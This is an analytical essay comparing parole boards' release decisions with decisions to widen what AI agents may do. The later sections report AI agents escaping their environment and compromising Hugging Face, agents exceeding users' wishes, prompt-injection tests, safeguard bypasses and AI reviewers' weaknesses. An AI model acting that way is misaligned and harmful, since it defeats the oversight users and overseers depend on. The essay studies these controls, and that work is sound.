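In their review of research on judges, *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) suspect that the field "probably focuses too heavily on judicial failings" and makes judges look worse than they are. They add that no study gives a usable estimate of how many cases such failings affect. Their caution is relevant to the original claims, which, read alone, suggest that surroundings largely control judges' decisions.

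Laboratory experiments and research on nurses at the end of a shift now provide fairly strong evidence against a large effect of tiredness, and the claim about lost sleep has not held up. The evidence on hunger is weaker, because the Ramadan study cannot separate the effect of hunger from that of religious observance.

The upper limits from the laboratory studies and the Swedish nurses are the most useful figures for parole. Suppose a judge grants 60% of requests when fresh. A depletion effect of d = 0.10 would lower that to about 56%, and an effect of d = 0.15 would lower it to about 53%. In the newer Israeli cases, the grant rate was about 14 percentage points lower for prisoners ten places further back. Depletion could therefore account for perhaps a third to a half of that decline at the top of its plausible range, and for much less at the 2016 estimate of d = 0.04. Judges might tire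 more than nurses do, but nobody has shown this directly.

Effects of a few percentage points that arise when decision-makers compare one case with another are more believable, although their direction varies. Asylum judges tended not to repeat their last ruling, but they also became more lenient over a sequence of cases. Both findings deserve some caution because Daniel Chen co-wrote both studies, as well as the Ramadan study, and because they come from the kind of asylum records in which the effect of heat turned out to be spurious. Independent researchers should test them on new cases with a plan fixed in advance, as the Swedish team did.

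All these effects are small compared with the differences between judges. A previous grant changed an asylum seeker's chances by about three percentage points in closely matched cases, while Chinese applicants' chances ranged from zero to 90% depending on the judge. The nurses' ratings also varied more from nurse to nurse than with fatigue. Among nurses who handled more than 200 calls, the share of callers given the highest urgency rating was 11.5% for a nurse at the 25th percentile and 19.5% for one at the 75th, though some of that gap reflects the hours they worked.

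## Comparing boards with statistical prediction and structured guidelines

If a prisoner's release depends so much on who hears the case, a legislature might prefer a formula or a fixed release date. Whether either would be better depends on how well boards use their discretion. Two American studies seem to disagree about this, largely because one compares a board with a statistical model and the other with fixed terms.

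### New York's board and a risk model

In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (2022), Laqueur and Copus linked New York parole hearing results to state arrest records. They trained a model on 4,168 men whom the board released between 2012 and 2015, using 91 facts about each man, such as age, sentence, time in prison and previous arrests. The model estimated each man's chance of any arrest, and of an arrest for a violent felony, within three years of release. It combined several prediction methods and gave the most weight to those that performed best on cases left out of training.

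When one man was later arrested and another was not, the model rated the first as riskier 79% of the time (72% for violent felonies), compared with 50% by chance. Yet the people the board released had similar predicted risks to the people it refused.

Laqueur and Copus then ranked all applicants by predicted risk and estimated what would have happened in 2015 if the board had released the lowest-risk applicants first. The last column of the table assumes the people the board refused were twice as risky as the model predicted.

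| | Board's decisions | Safest first | Safest first, doubled risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any arrest, if the board released the same number | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Violent felony arrest, if the board released the same number | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| Release rate, if arrest rates stayed the same | 20% | 80% | 49% |

The last column doubles the predicted risk because the model was trained only on people the board had released, and the board may have refused others for good reasons that aren't in the records. Doubling is probably cautious enough, since among 6,784 men who were refused parole and left prison when their sentences ended, 11.7% were arrested for a violent felony, compared with a predicted 9%.

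The board could have released more than twice as many people without raising the arrest rate because its choices lowered that rate very little. Laqueur and Copus predict that if the board had released everyone between 2012 and 2015, 35% would have had a new arrest, compared with 31% of those it did release.

But releasing more people at the same arrest rate would lead to more arrests. For every 1,000 applicants in 2015, the board released about 200, of whom 66 were arrested again within three years. If it had released 490 with the same arrest rate, about 162 would have been arrested. Crime would still increase, but by less than this difference, because many of the additional people would have left prison before long anyway.

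The board may also lawfully refuse parole for reasons other than risk, and Laqueur and Copus cannot tell whether it misjudged risk or put something else first. They suspect that retribution or fear of blame influenced the board. About 1% of people released after a second-degree murder conviction were arrested for a violent crime, compared with almost 12% of those released after third-degree burglary, which suggests that the board held murderers to a much stricter standard.

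However, the detailed results show that the board released both groups slightly more often than other applicants, by about four and three percentage points. The board therefore gave two groups with very different risks about the same chance of release at each hearing. This shows how loosely its decisions followed risk, but it does not rule out retribution, because some of the murderers may already have been refused parole several times.

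Laqueur and Copus also found that if the board had been required to release equal shares of each racial group, the highest release rate it could have reached without raising arrest rates would have stayed within 1% of the rate possible without that requirement. This does not settle what caused the racial gap in New York, but it means the state could have closed the gap without raising arrest rates.

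### What Georgia's board knew

Many states have replaced parole boards with fixed terms, which do not depend on anything that happens after sentencing. Kuziemko, in *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?* (2013), tested whether a board's judgement has any advantage over fixed terms. This is normally hard to measure because prisoners serve the time the board recommends. If a board holds riskier people longer, and the extra time lowers their risk, everyone may leave prison about equally likely to reoffend. The board would then appear unable to distinguish high-risk from low-risk prisoners.

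In March 1981 Georgia's governor ordered the prison department to free several hundred beds for people held in overcrowded local jails. The department released nonviolent prisoners in order of the release dates the parole board had already set. Prisoners with the earliest dates left a few days early and those with the latest left about a year early, so people with different board recommendations served the same time.

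Kuziemko studied 519 of these prisoners. Among those who had served the same amount of time, each additional month the board had recommended was associated with a 3.6-percentage-point higher chance of returning to prison within three years. If two men both left after 12 months, but the board had recommended 14 months for one and 18 for the other, the second would be about 14 percentage points more likely to return.

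Each additional month served lowered the chance of return by about 3.3 points. The board's longer terms therefore roughly offset the higher risk of the people who received them.

The board also seems to have known things that a simple formula would have missed. When Kuziemko controlled for age, race, sex, offence, employment and previous imprisonment, the 3.6-point estimate fell by less than a quarter, although it was then only weakly significant. She could not check whether the board was relying on conduct in prison, because Georgia did not yet keep the necessary records.

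### What prisoners lose with a fixed term

A later reform in Georgia showed another benefit of discretion. People convicted of certain crimes after 1997, mostly robbery and assault, had to serve at least 90% of their sentences. Prisoners in this group already served nearly that much on average, so the rule lengthened their time in prison by only about two months compared with other prisoners. Its main effect was to remove their hope of getting out much earlier.

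Kuziemko compared the change in this group with the change among people convicted of other crimes. With controls for background and time served, the new rule raised the share who returned to prison within three years by 6.5 percentage points; the average across the whole sample was 21.9%. Prisoners under the rule also completed about 0.13 fewer rehabilitation programmes a year, compared with an average of 0.58. They seem to have broken more prison rules too, though the rise in average infractions is clear only when the most extreme 2% of records are excluded.

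The 90% rule covered more serious crimes, so the comparison could mislead if the two groups' rates of return to prison were already changing differently before the rule. But the increase in returns to prison began with people sentenced in the first year of the rule, and it remained when Kuziemko compared them only with prisoners serving longer sentences. GCN (2024) describes a later study, which found that a similar law raised the chance of returning to prison by 4.8 percentage points, or 23%.

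The Georgia and New York findings are compatible. A board can choose release dates better than a judge could have set them years earlier and still predict arrests less accurately than a model that uses 91 facts about each person. The caseloads also differed, since Georgia's 1981 sample consisted of nonviolent prisoners with short sentences, while many New York applicants had committed murder, which gives a board more reason to consider punishment.

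Kuziemko's results also give a reason to doubt the most optimistic New York estimates. The New York model used almost no information about behaviour in prison. If the board had released people by such a model, prisoners would have had less reason to behave well or join programmes, and more of them might have reoffended than the model predicted. Laqueur and Copus use their model to show how much the board's decisions could improve, and do not propose that the board adopt it.

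### Showing the board a forecast

A state can instead give the board a risk prediction and leave the decision to its members, but this may not make their decisions follow risk. New York's board had adopted a risk score called COMPAS before most of the decisions that Laqueur and Copus studied, and those decisions were still only weakly related to predicted risk.

In a more direct test, *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) evaluated forecasts that Berk had helped develop for Pennsylvania's parole board. The model predicted whether each prisoner would be arrested for a violent crime, arrested for a nonviolent crime or not arrested. Each forecast had a label showing how consistently the model made that prediction.

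The state introduced the forecasts gradually between July and December 2012. Some were ready before the hearing and others came too late, largely because of delays in preparing the data. Berk used this difference in timing as an approximate experiment. Among 14,283 people at their first hearing, the board paroled 58% of those with a forecast and 62% of those without.

Prisoners with and without forecasts were similar in most respects, but across all the hearings in the study, 54% of those with forecasts were serving time for a violent offence, compared with 34% of those without. The board's parole rate was about ten percentage points lower for violent offenders than for others. The difference in offence types alone could account for around two points of the four-point gap (0.20 × 10).

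The next table shows the share paroled among people whose forecasts had the highest consistency label:

| Forecast | Nonviolent offence, board did not see it | Nonviolent offence, board saw it | Violent offence, board did not see it | Violent offence, board saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent arrest | 54% | 39% | 40% | 41% |
| Nonviolent arrest | 51% | 52% | 47% | 45% |
| No arrest | 70% | 73% | 58% | 60% |

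The only large change was for people in prison for a nonviolent offence who the model predicted would commit a violent one. The board had the most to learn from forecasts about this group. In other cases, the board already tended to release lower-risk people more often, and Berk concludes that the overall pattern hardly changed.

Berk also modeled the board's decisions to estimate how many individual outcomes the forecasts might have changed. The results suggested that with forecasts the board would have refused 17% of the people it had paroled without them, and paroled 48% of those it had refused. Together these reversals make up about 29% of decisions. But the model misclassified about 30% of the board's decisions, so it would have produced about as many apparent reversals even if the forecasts had changed nothing.

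The results for rearrest look much better. Berk compared 10,381 people released before and after the forecasts became widely available, allowing for a steady trend over time. The odds of a violent arrest under supervision, compared with no arrest, fell by 34%, and those of a nonviolent arrest fell by 19%. Violent arrests fell from about 3.3% to 2.3% of parolees, and nonviolent arrests fell from about 31% to 27%.

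It is uncertain whether the forecasts caused these reductions. They were introduced over six months, so there was no clear date on which to expect a sudden change. When Berk allowed for a curved trend instead of a straight one, the estimates stayed similar but were no longer statistically significant. Another change in parole practice around the same time could also have lowered arrests, though Berk knew of none. The forecasts also barely changed whom the board released, so it would be surprising if they had prevented so many arrests.

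### Guidelines and structured decision guides

Guidelines go further than a forecast because they recommend a decision. In the early 1970s, the United States Board of Parole introduced an influential set that used a grid to combine the seriousness of the offence with a score for the risk of reoffending. Each cell gave a usual range of months to serve, and board members could go outside it if they explained why.

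Such a grid should reduce pattern noise because it fixes how much each factor counts. To test this, researchers would need to compare how much the same members disagreed before and after the grid was introduced. Beck's 1974 study of representatives at federal hearings does not allow this comparison, but it found shorter terms for prisoners who had a representative, which hints that the grid did not remove every outside influence.

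Guidelines can also discourage boards from using what they know. Georgia's board had its own grid by the mid-1990s, and Kuziemko found that prisoners' terms tended to follow its recommendations. She suggests that the board may have matched time to risk more closely in 1981 because it had no grid. However, the two periods involve different prisoners and methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

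A structured decision guide is a form or scoring scheme that sets out which factors parole board members should weigh and in what order. Washington State's Juvenile Board uses one to make its decisions more consistent and transparent. But Beckett and Frost report that the board cited risk scores selectively, exaggerated prisoners' misconduct and penalised people for not having completed programmes, even when they had never refused any. Courts have found at least three times that the board abused its discretion.

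The Washington board found white prisoners releasable in 70.5% of hearings and people of colour in 60%, though with only 124 hearings the gap could easily be due to chance. The board's decisions show that members can complete a structured form and still interpret the same facts inconsistently, much as Alabama's board completed its score sheets and then ignored the totals. This doesn't prove that the Washington guide failed, because nobody knows how the board would have decided without it.

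### Written reasons, breaks and case order

Written reasons might make decisions more consistent by forcing board members to think carefully and justify themselves to others. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) describes four preregistered experiments on whether having to give reasons affects how readily people depart from a legal rule when following it seems unfair. Earlier experiments examined whether giving reasons protects judges from cognitive biases.

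Two parole board members who disagree about the purpose of parole can both write lawful reasons. Experiments on whether people follow a clear rule are therefore weak evidence of whether writing reasons would make those members' decisions more alike.

Since 2016, New York's board has had to explain in writing any refusal that departs from the COMPAS score. The release rate then rose from about 20% in 2012–2015 to 31% in 2017 and 43% in 2018. But the board had also received bad publicity in 2016, and in 2017 the governor appointed six new commissioners and declined to reappoint three others. Any of these could have raised the rate. A board could isolate the effect of written explanations by requiring detailed ones in a random half of its cases and checking whether panels' grant rates moved closer together in that half.

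Scheduled breaks and random case order are still only proposals. The Israeli data roughly indicate what more breaks could achieve, if the sequence of decisions causes the decline during a session and the decline disappears after each break. In the newer rulings, the grant rate fell by about 1.4 percentage points with each successive case. Over a ten-case session, the last prisoner's chance of parole would be about 12 points lower than the first's. If the judge took a break after every five cases, the difference between the first and last prisoner in each group of five would be less than six points.

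Random order would stop that disadvantage from falling mainly on people without lawyers, though it would not remove it. It would also allow the clean test that the Israeli data do not provide. A computer could draw the order each morning at almost no cost, so boards have little reason not to try it.

### Louisiana's risk score

Louisiana shows how a consistent rule can fail. In 2024 the state abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime after 1 August of that year. A second law required most people already in prison to have a low score on a risk tool called TIGER to get a parole hearing. ProPublica reports that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high scores, though not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. According to seven national experts, no other state uses a score to exclude so many people automatically.

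Most of the score depends on facts that a prisoner cannot change, such as age at first arrest, work history, past crimes and earlier parole violations. It does not count rehabilitation in prison. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, had completed anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his hearing, the prison department told him that his moderate score made him ineligible.

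Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar criminal history, but his hearing was in 2021, before the new law. His warden praised his efforts to overcome addiction, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. His success does not prove the score wrong, since many people in a moderate-risk group will stay out of trouble. But the board could consider evidence about him that the current rule excludes.

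Keith Nordyke, who helped to create TIGER, said it was meant to identify the prisoners who most needed treatment and training. Louisiana State University, which helped to develop the tool, describes how law students used low scores to argue for people's release. Under the new law, however, the prisoners whom the tool marks as most in need of help cannot ask the board to recognise their progress.

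Paroles fell from 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect, but the score is only one reason. The state also began requiring a unanimous vote and a longer clean disciplinary record, and the governor appointed five new members to the seven-member board. Officials cancelled at least 70 hearings because of scores between August and mid-December 2024, or about 16 a month. Even if all of those hearings would have led to parole, the cancellations would explain only about 16 of the monthly drop of 26 paroles.

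*Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reports a research group's prediction that the restrictions on parole will double the state's prison population by 2034. Kuziemko's findings suggest a further harm, because prisoners with moderate scores can no longer earn a hearing by behaving well, and Georgia's 90% rule removed a similar incentive. Alexander told ProPublica that prisoners had lost hope and turned to drugs and violence.

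The rule treats people with equal scores equally, so differences between board members cannot affect who gets a hearing. It is also not arbitrary by the test of whether the law would allow the reason for a decision, because the legislature chose the rule openly. But it leaves out information relevant to risk in every case, and it may perpetuate earlier disparities. Critics point out that police arrest Black people more often for drug offences even though rates of drug use are similar, and that people from poor areas have had fewer chances to build a work history.

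### Should the hungry judges justify AI in courts?

Supporters of statistical tools in courts often cite the Israeli parole study. Critics worry that these tools may be biased, that companies keep how the tools work secret, and that judges may trust them too much. The economist Jennifer Doleac and others have answered that human judges are biased too, and that even hunger affects their decisions.

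Chatziathanasiou objected in 2022 that this answer distorts the choice. If judges kept people in prison because they were hungry, almost any alternative would look better, and legislators might not examine its risks closely. He uses the term "problem gerrymandering" for selecting evidence to make a favoured solution look necessary. If Israel had handed these decisions to an algorithm because of the study, it might have taken on new risks without solving a real problem.

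He adds that exaggerated claims damage trust in courts, which depend on public support for their independence. Far-right politicians in Germany have already cited the hungry judge finding to demand less money for judges and harsher sentences. He argues that legislators should not change the law until several studies agree.

The newer Israeli rulings, published after his essay, make it more likely than he allowed that case order affects decisions. They are not enough to support the argument he criticised, because the effect is much smaller than originally reported and may have nothing to do with hunger.

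In New York, release rates differed by 20 percentage points between panels with different commissioners, and the board's choices barely lowered the arrest rate. These findings make a better case for statistical tools than the Israeli study of hungry judges, because they are stronger evidence of a problem and the harm to prisoners is much greater. Chatziathanasiou himself accepts that human bias can be a valid argument for decision aids.

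These comparisons do not show that a court or board should adopt an algorithm. A state could reduce differences between members by publishing their votes or using larger panels, and only the legislature can settle whether parole is meant to punish. Statistical tools are most useful for estimating risk, which is only part of the decision. Pennsylvania's results suggest that a board can use such estimates while still making the decision itself. A state that wants firmer evidence should show the forecasts to randomly chosen panels, then compare whom they release and how many of those people return to prison with the results from the other panels.

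## Human decisions to widen what AI systems may do

A parole board decides how much freedom to give someone whose future conduct it can only estimate, and people now face a similar question about AI systems. A *permission decision* is a choice by a user, company or government to let an AI system do more, or act with less checking. Many of these decisions concern agents, AI systems that can run programs, change files and send messages as well as answer questions.

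### Users who approve an agent's actions

Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, used to ask users for permission before running most commands, which could mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own product. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

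If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did not know which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

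The testers knew someone was evaluating them and had no project of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. But real users are evidently willing to refuse some things, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

Many users avoid permission requests altogether. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and many of these rules covered practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. Codex, a competing agent, lets users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's account of running it. A session-wide approval can therefore cover many later actions that the user never sees.

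Automatic approval is also more common among experienced users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as "a steady accumulation of trust".

Some of the increase may have causes other than trust. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted fewer interruptions from the start. The same study found that experienced users interrupted the agent in 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they may be watching its work instead of approving each step, which helps only when they can stop or undo the damage in time.

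### From a human reviewer to an AI reviewer

Developers have begun to use a second AI system, instead of the user, to check an AI system's actions. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user chose otherwise. In this mode, a separate AI classifier checks actions that could do damage and blocks those it rates as too risky. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

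OpenAI had released a similar feature for Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside the company with 10,000 actions. The agent took 9,280 of them within the sandbox, a restricted area where it may work freely. The AI reviewer examined the other 720 and approved 713. Three ended with a question to the user, who would otherwise have been asked about all 720.

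OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox's boundaries do stay the same, but the feature removes a person from more than 99% of the checks. Whether the agent has more freedom in practice therefore depends on how well the AI reviewer does those checks.

Trębacz and her co-authors say that AI agents' permissions should grow, and they want agents that people can trust with "the same level of permissions as employees". They write that "We do not live in that future today", but add in a footnote that it could arrive as soon as late 2026. They expect such agents to have common sense and to resist attempts to mislead them, but do not say how much of either would be enough. The parole statutes of New York and Israel also do not specify how much risk is acceptable.

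The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability. On that view, a developer who widens an agent's permissions owes users a reason beyond the agent's improvement.

### Companies and governments

Companies also decide what whole models may do. The Knight essay notes that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must add safeguards, treats even "low-level autonomous capabilities" as a sign of significantly higher risk. Someone must still judge whether a model has crossed such a threshold.

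A company can also narrow what its AI systems may do. In August 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI then paused parts of its work on its most advanced models.

The clearest government example is the United States' treatment of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for selected organisations working on cyber defence.

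| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2 June | An executive order sets up voluntary testing and disclaims any licensing requirement |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic withdraws both for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations, and OpenAI limits its new GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
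| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to general use |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests.

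The government may have lifted the controls because of the new filter, much as a parole board might release a prisoner because he has completed a treatment course. Outsiders cannot tell, because the government published no standard for the decision. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the cause of the ban "hotly debated". Some people blamed Anthropic for sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company, while others saw the ban as an extension of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

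Critics with different politics object to the lack of rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, both describe the June order as a licensing scheme in practice. The administration reportedly finished its framework for testing models in August but kept it secret. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders could not be sure which models it covered. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based".

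Nobody outside the government can tell whether the June decisions were arbitrary without knowing the rule behind them. Officials may need to keep evidence about a security weakness secret, but they could still publish the criteria they use to judge it.

### Do AI reviewers and human users differ as parole commissioners do?

In New York, parole release rates differed by 20 percentage points between a lenient commissioner's panels and a strict one's. Users' settings differ at least as widely, since some approve every command and others none. This does not show that two users would decide the same request differently, because someone working on a disposable test project can sensibly allow more than someone working on a hospital's records. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses automatic approval for his own code but checks each step himself when the work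 affects other teams.

The experiment with planted commands removes most of this difficulty, because the testers worked in the same kind of environment. Most approved the dangerous command and some refused it. But each tester saw only one such command, so a refusal could reflect either a lasting habit of care or momentary attention. Lasting differences between users are therefore a reasonable inference, but they have not been measured. Researchers could test for them by planting 20 commands in each tester's work over several weeks.

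Government decisions offer even less to compare. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days and GPT-5.6 was restricted for 12, but the models differed, and the government acted on Fable 5 after its release and on GPT-5.6 before its release.

### Public pressure

OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident is a documented case of a company pulling back because of one event, much as a parole board may become stricter after a notorious crime. But the company had a much better reason to do so than a parole board would. Copies of the same model share the same weaknesses, so a serious failure by one is strong evidence about the rest.

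People who want AI systems to be allowed to do more also put pressure on these decisions. While the June restrictions were in force, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, publicly warned that limiting access put the country's AI strategy at risk. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported the dispute on 29 June, and the government lifted the controls the next day. The timing does not show that the criticism had any effect, since talks about the new filter had been under way for two weeks. But unlike most prisoners, a company whose product the government blocks has powerful people to speak for it.

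### The easy answer

Denying release is the easy decision for a parole board, but a busy user deciding whether to let an AI system do more finds it easier to approve, because the work can then continue. A user who refuses has to find another way to do it.

The formula for the highest risk a parole board should accept also applies to a user deciding whether to approve an AI system's command. If a dangerous approval does 999 times as much harm as a needless refusal, the user should approve a command only when the chance of danger is below 1 / (1 + 999), or 0.1%. But if nine tenths of the harm from a dangerous approval falls on an employer or on strangers, and the user ignores that part, the user's limit rises to 1 / (1 + 99.9), or about 1%. Even a rested, attentive user would then accept about ten times as much risk as they should.

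The tester experiment and the 97% approval rate are consistent with a bias towards approving requests, but they do not measure it directly. A fair test would reverse the default for a random half of users, so that each command ran unless they stopped it within a minute, and compare how many dangerous commands ran in each group.

Governments have no fixed default when deciding whether an AI model may be released. Before June 2026, a US company could release a model unless someone intervened. OpenAI's decision to wait for clearance suggests that the default has begun to shift towards withholding release, although two episodes are too few to establish a rule.

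### Order and workload

The closest match to the Israeli order effect comes from the same experiment. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Converting this drop the same way as the Israeli figures gives an effect size (d) of about 0.75, far above the 0.10 to 0.15 that tiredness could explain, based on laboratory tests and the study of Swedish nurses.

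Something other than tiredness is therefore probably involved. After 50 harmless requests, a tester has good reason to expect that the next will be harmless too. The testers who had already answered 50 may also have been the least careful from the beginning, because people who click quickly get through more requests. Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it did not, this kind of selection could account for part of the decline, as it could in the Israeli graph.

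Among other developers, Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that users of coding agents stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests. Human involvement also falls as tasks get harder. Anthropic's February study estimated that people were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, partly because approving each of so many steps becomes impractical.

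### Traits that do not predict conduct

The New York parole board's decisions were only loosely related to risk. A decision to widen what an AI system may do would have the same fault if it depended on the developer's political standing or on how confidently the system explained itself.

Anthropic uses an AI reviewer to spot when an agent's actions go beyond what the user wanted. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's commentary or the results its tools return. It did worse when Anthropic included both the commentary and the results. Anthropic suspects that how the agent presented its actions influenced the reviewer, though the longer text could also have been harder to read. A parole board cannot easily exclude a prisoner's manner from a hearing the way Anthropic excludes an agent's commentary.

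The claim that politics affected the Fable decision remains an inference. If the weaker models could do the same things, as Anthropic found, the reported behaviour was a poor reason to single out Fable 5. But Anthropic had a stake in the decision, and officials may have known more than they disclosed.

A good record can also mislead. A prisoner's disciplinary history describes the same person the board would release. A permission rule that a user writes after months of harmless work with one AI model, however, will normally stay in the settings file when a new model replaces it, even though the user's trust was based on the old model's work.

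### Why repeated requests drift towards approval

An approval usually ends the process, whereas a refused applicant can often try again. If five reviewers each have an independent 20% chance of approving a request, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or 33%. An applicant who can ask all five therefore has a 67% chance of approval.

The drift depends on how much the reviewers disagree. If they all agreed on which 20% of requests to approve, asking again would change nothing. The third column of the table shows an intermediate case, in which every reviewer would always reject the same half of the requests and each of the others has a 40% chance of approval at every review. In the last column, two independent reviewers must both approve a request.

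| Number of reviews | 20% chance each time | Half the requests hopeless | Two reviewers must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% | 8% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% | 12% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% | 18% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% | 34% |

An AI agent that is refused permission can ask again within seconds, whereas a prisoner denied parole may wait months or years for another hearing. Anthropic limits these repeat requests by returning to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. In Anthropic's experiment, the AI reviewer missed 11% of dangerous commands. If its errors were independent, an agent that made three attempts would get a dangerous command through about 30% of the time (1 − 0.89³). The agent usually tries something safer after a block, so the true figure should be lower.

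After the third block, the user decides, and in the experiment people approved 86% of dangerous commands. Users may pay more attention to a rare question after several blocks than to the fiftieth routine one, but Anthropic has not published a test of this.

The calculation also applies to separate companies. If five developers each have a 20% chance of giving their agents a risky permission, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. Israel's parole law contains a possible remedy for repeated requests to the same authority. A prisoner who has been refused must normally show that circumstances have changed. A company or regulator could require evidence that the AI system has changed, and show each new reviewer the earlier refusals.

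### Criteria, second reviewers and AI evaluators

After the June dispute, Anthropic began drafting published criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would rate a method of bypassing a model's safeguards on four points: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use in an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the method in the Amazon report would have scored low on the first point. Such ratings would at least let outsiders see where a company and a government disagree. Alabama's board ignored its own score sheets for years, so a regulator would also need to publish its decisions alongside the scores.

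Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, the AI reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and allowed 116. The human testers stopped six of those 116. They would have stopped about 16 if their errors had been independent of the AI's. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands the AI reviewer missed were apparently also hard for people to recognise.

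The AI reviewer did far better than the testers, but other results are less impressive. Anthropic assembled 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of similar invented cases. Trębacz and her co-authors warn that it offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

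Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the rate there would look lower than it was.

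AI evaluators can also have order effects. A language model choosing the better of two answers may favour the one in a particular position, so careful researchers run each comparison in both orders. Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked dangerous commands equally often however long the session had lasted, which is evidence against a decline like the human one. But in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger and then wrongly treated something earlier in the session as consent, such as the user's approval of a similar action. A user's hasty approval can therefore lead the reviewer to allow something worse later.

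The way companies judge these reviewers creates a further risk. OpenAI measured its reviewer's convenience partly by how often it approved actions that users had approved. If users approve almost everything, a reviewer can score well by doing the same. OpenAI guards against this with separate tests on dangerous actions, and those tests deserve more weight than the approval rate.

A single AI reviewer applies the same standard to every user, which removes differences between decision-makers. It also repeats its errors wherever it is used, as Louisiana's risk score does.

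### Testing the same case many times

Developers can run an AI system or an AI reviewer through the same task as often as they like, whereas a parole board cannot release the same prisoner repeatedly to see how often he reoffends. If a reviewer approves an identical request in only six runs out of ten, its decisions contain occasion noise, meaning they vary even though the case has not changed. If its approval rate changes when only the developer's name is changed, it is using an extraneous factor. With 1,000 runs of each version, chance alone would rarely shift the difference between the two approval rates by more than about four percentage points.

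Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, ran 72 scenarios ten times each. In each scenario, a web page or other material contained hidden instructions meant to make the agent harm its user. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below 0.4% (3 ÷ 720). But runs of the same scenario are similar, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises that upper bound to about 4% (3 ÷ 72).

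Such tests measure only the situations someone thought to include, and a system may behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested. They also cannot show that a consistent reviewer is right. Still, they avoid the main obstacle in the parole studies, because every reviewer can decide the same cases. Companies could audit human reviewers too, by planting the same harmless and dangerous requests in different people's work.

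### If AI systems have interests, and if they do not

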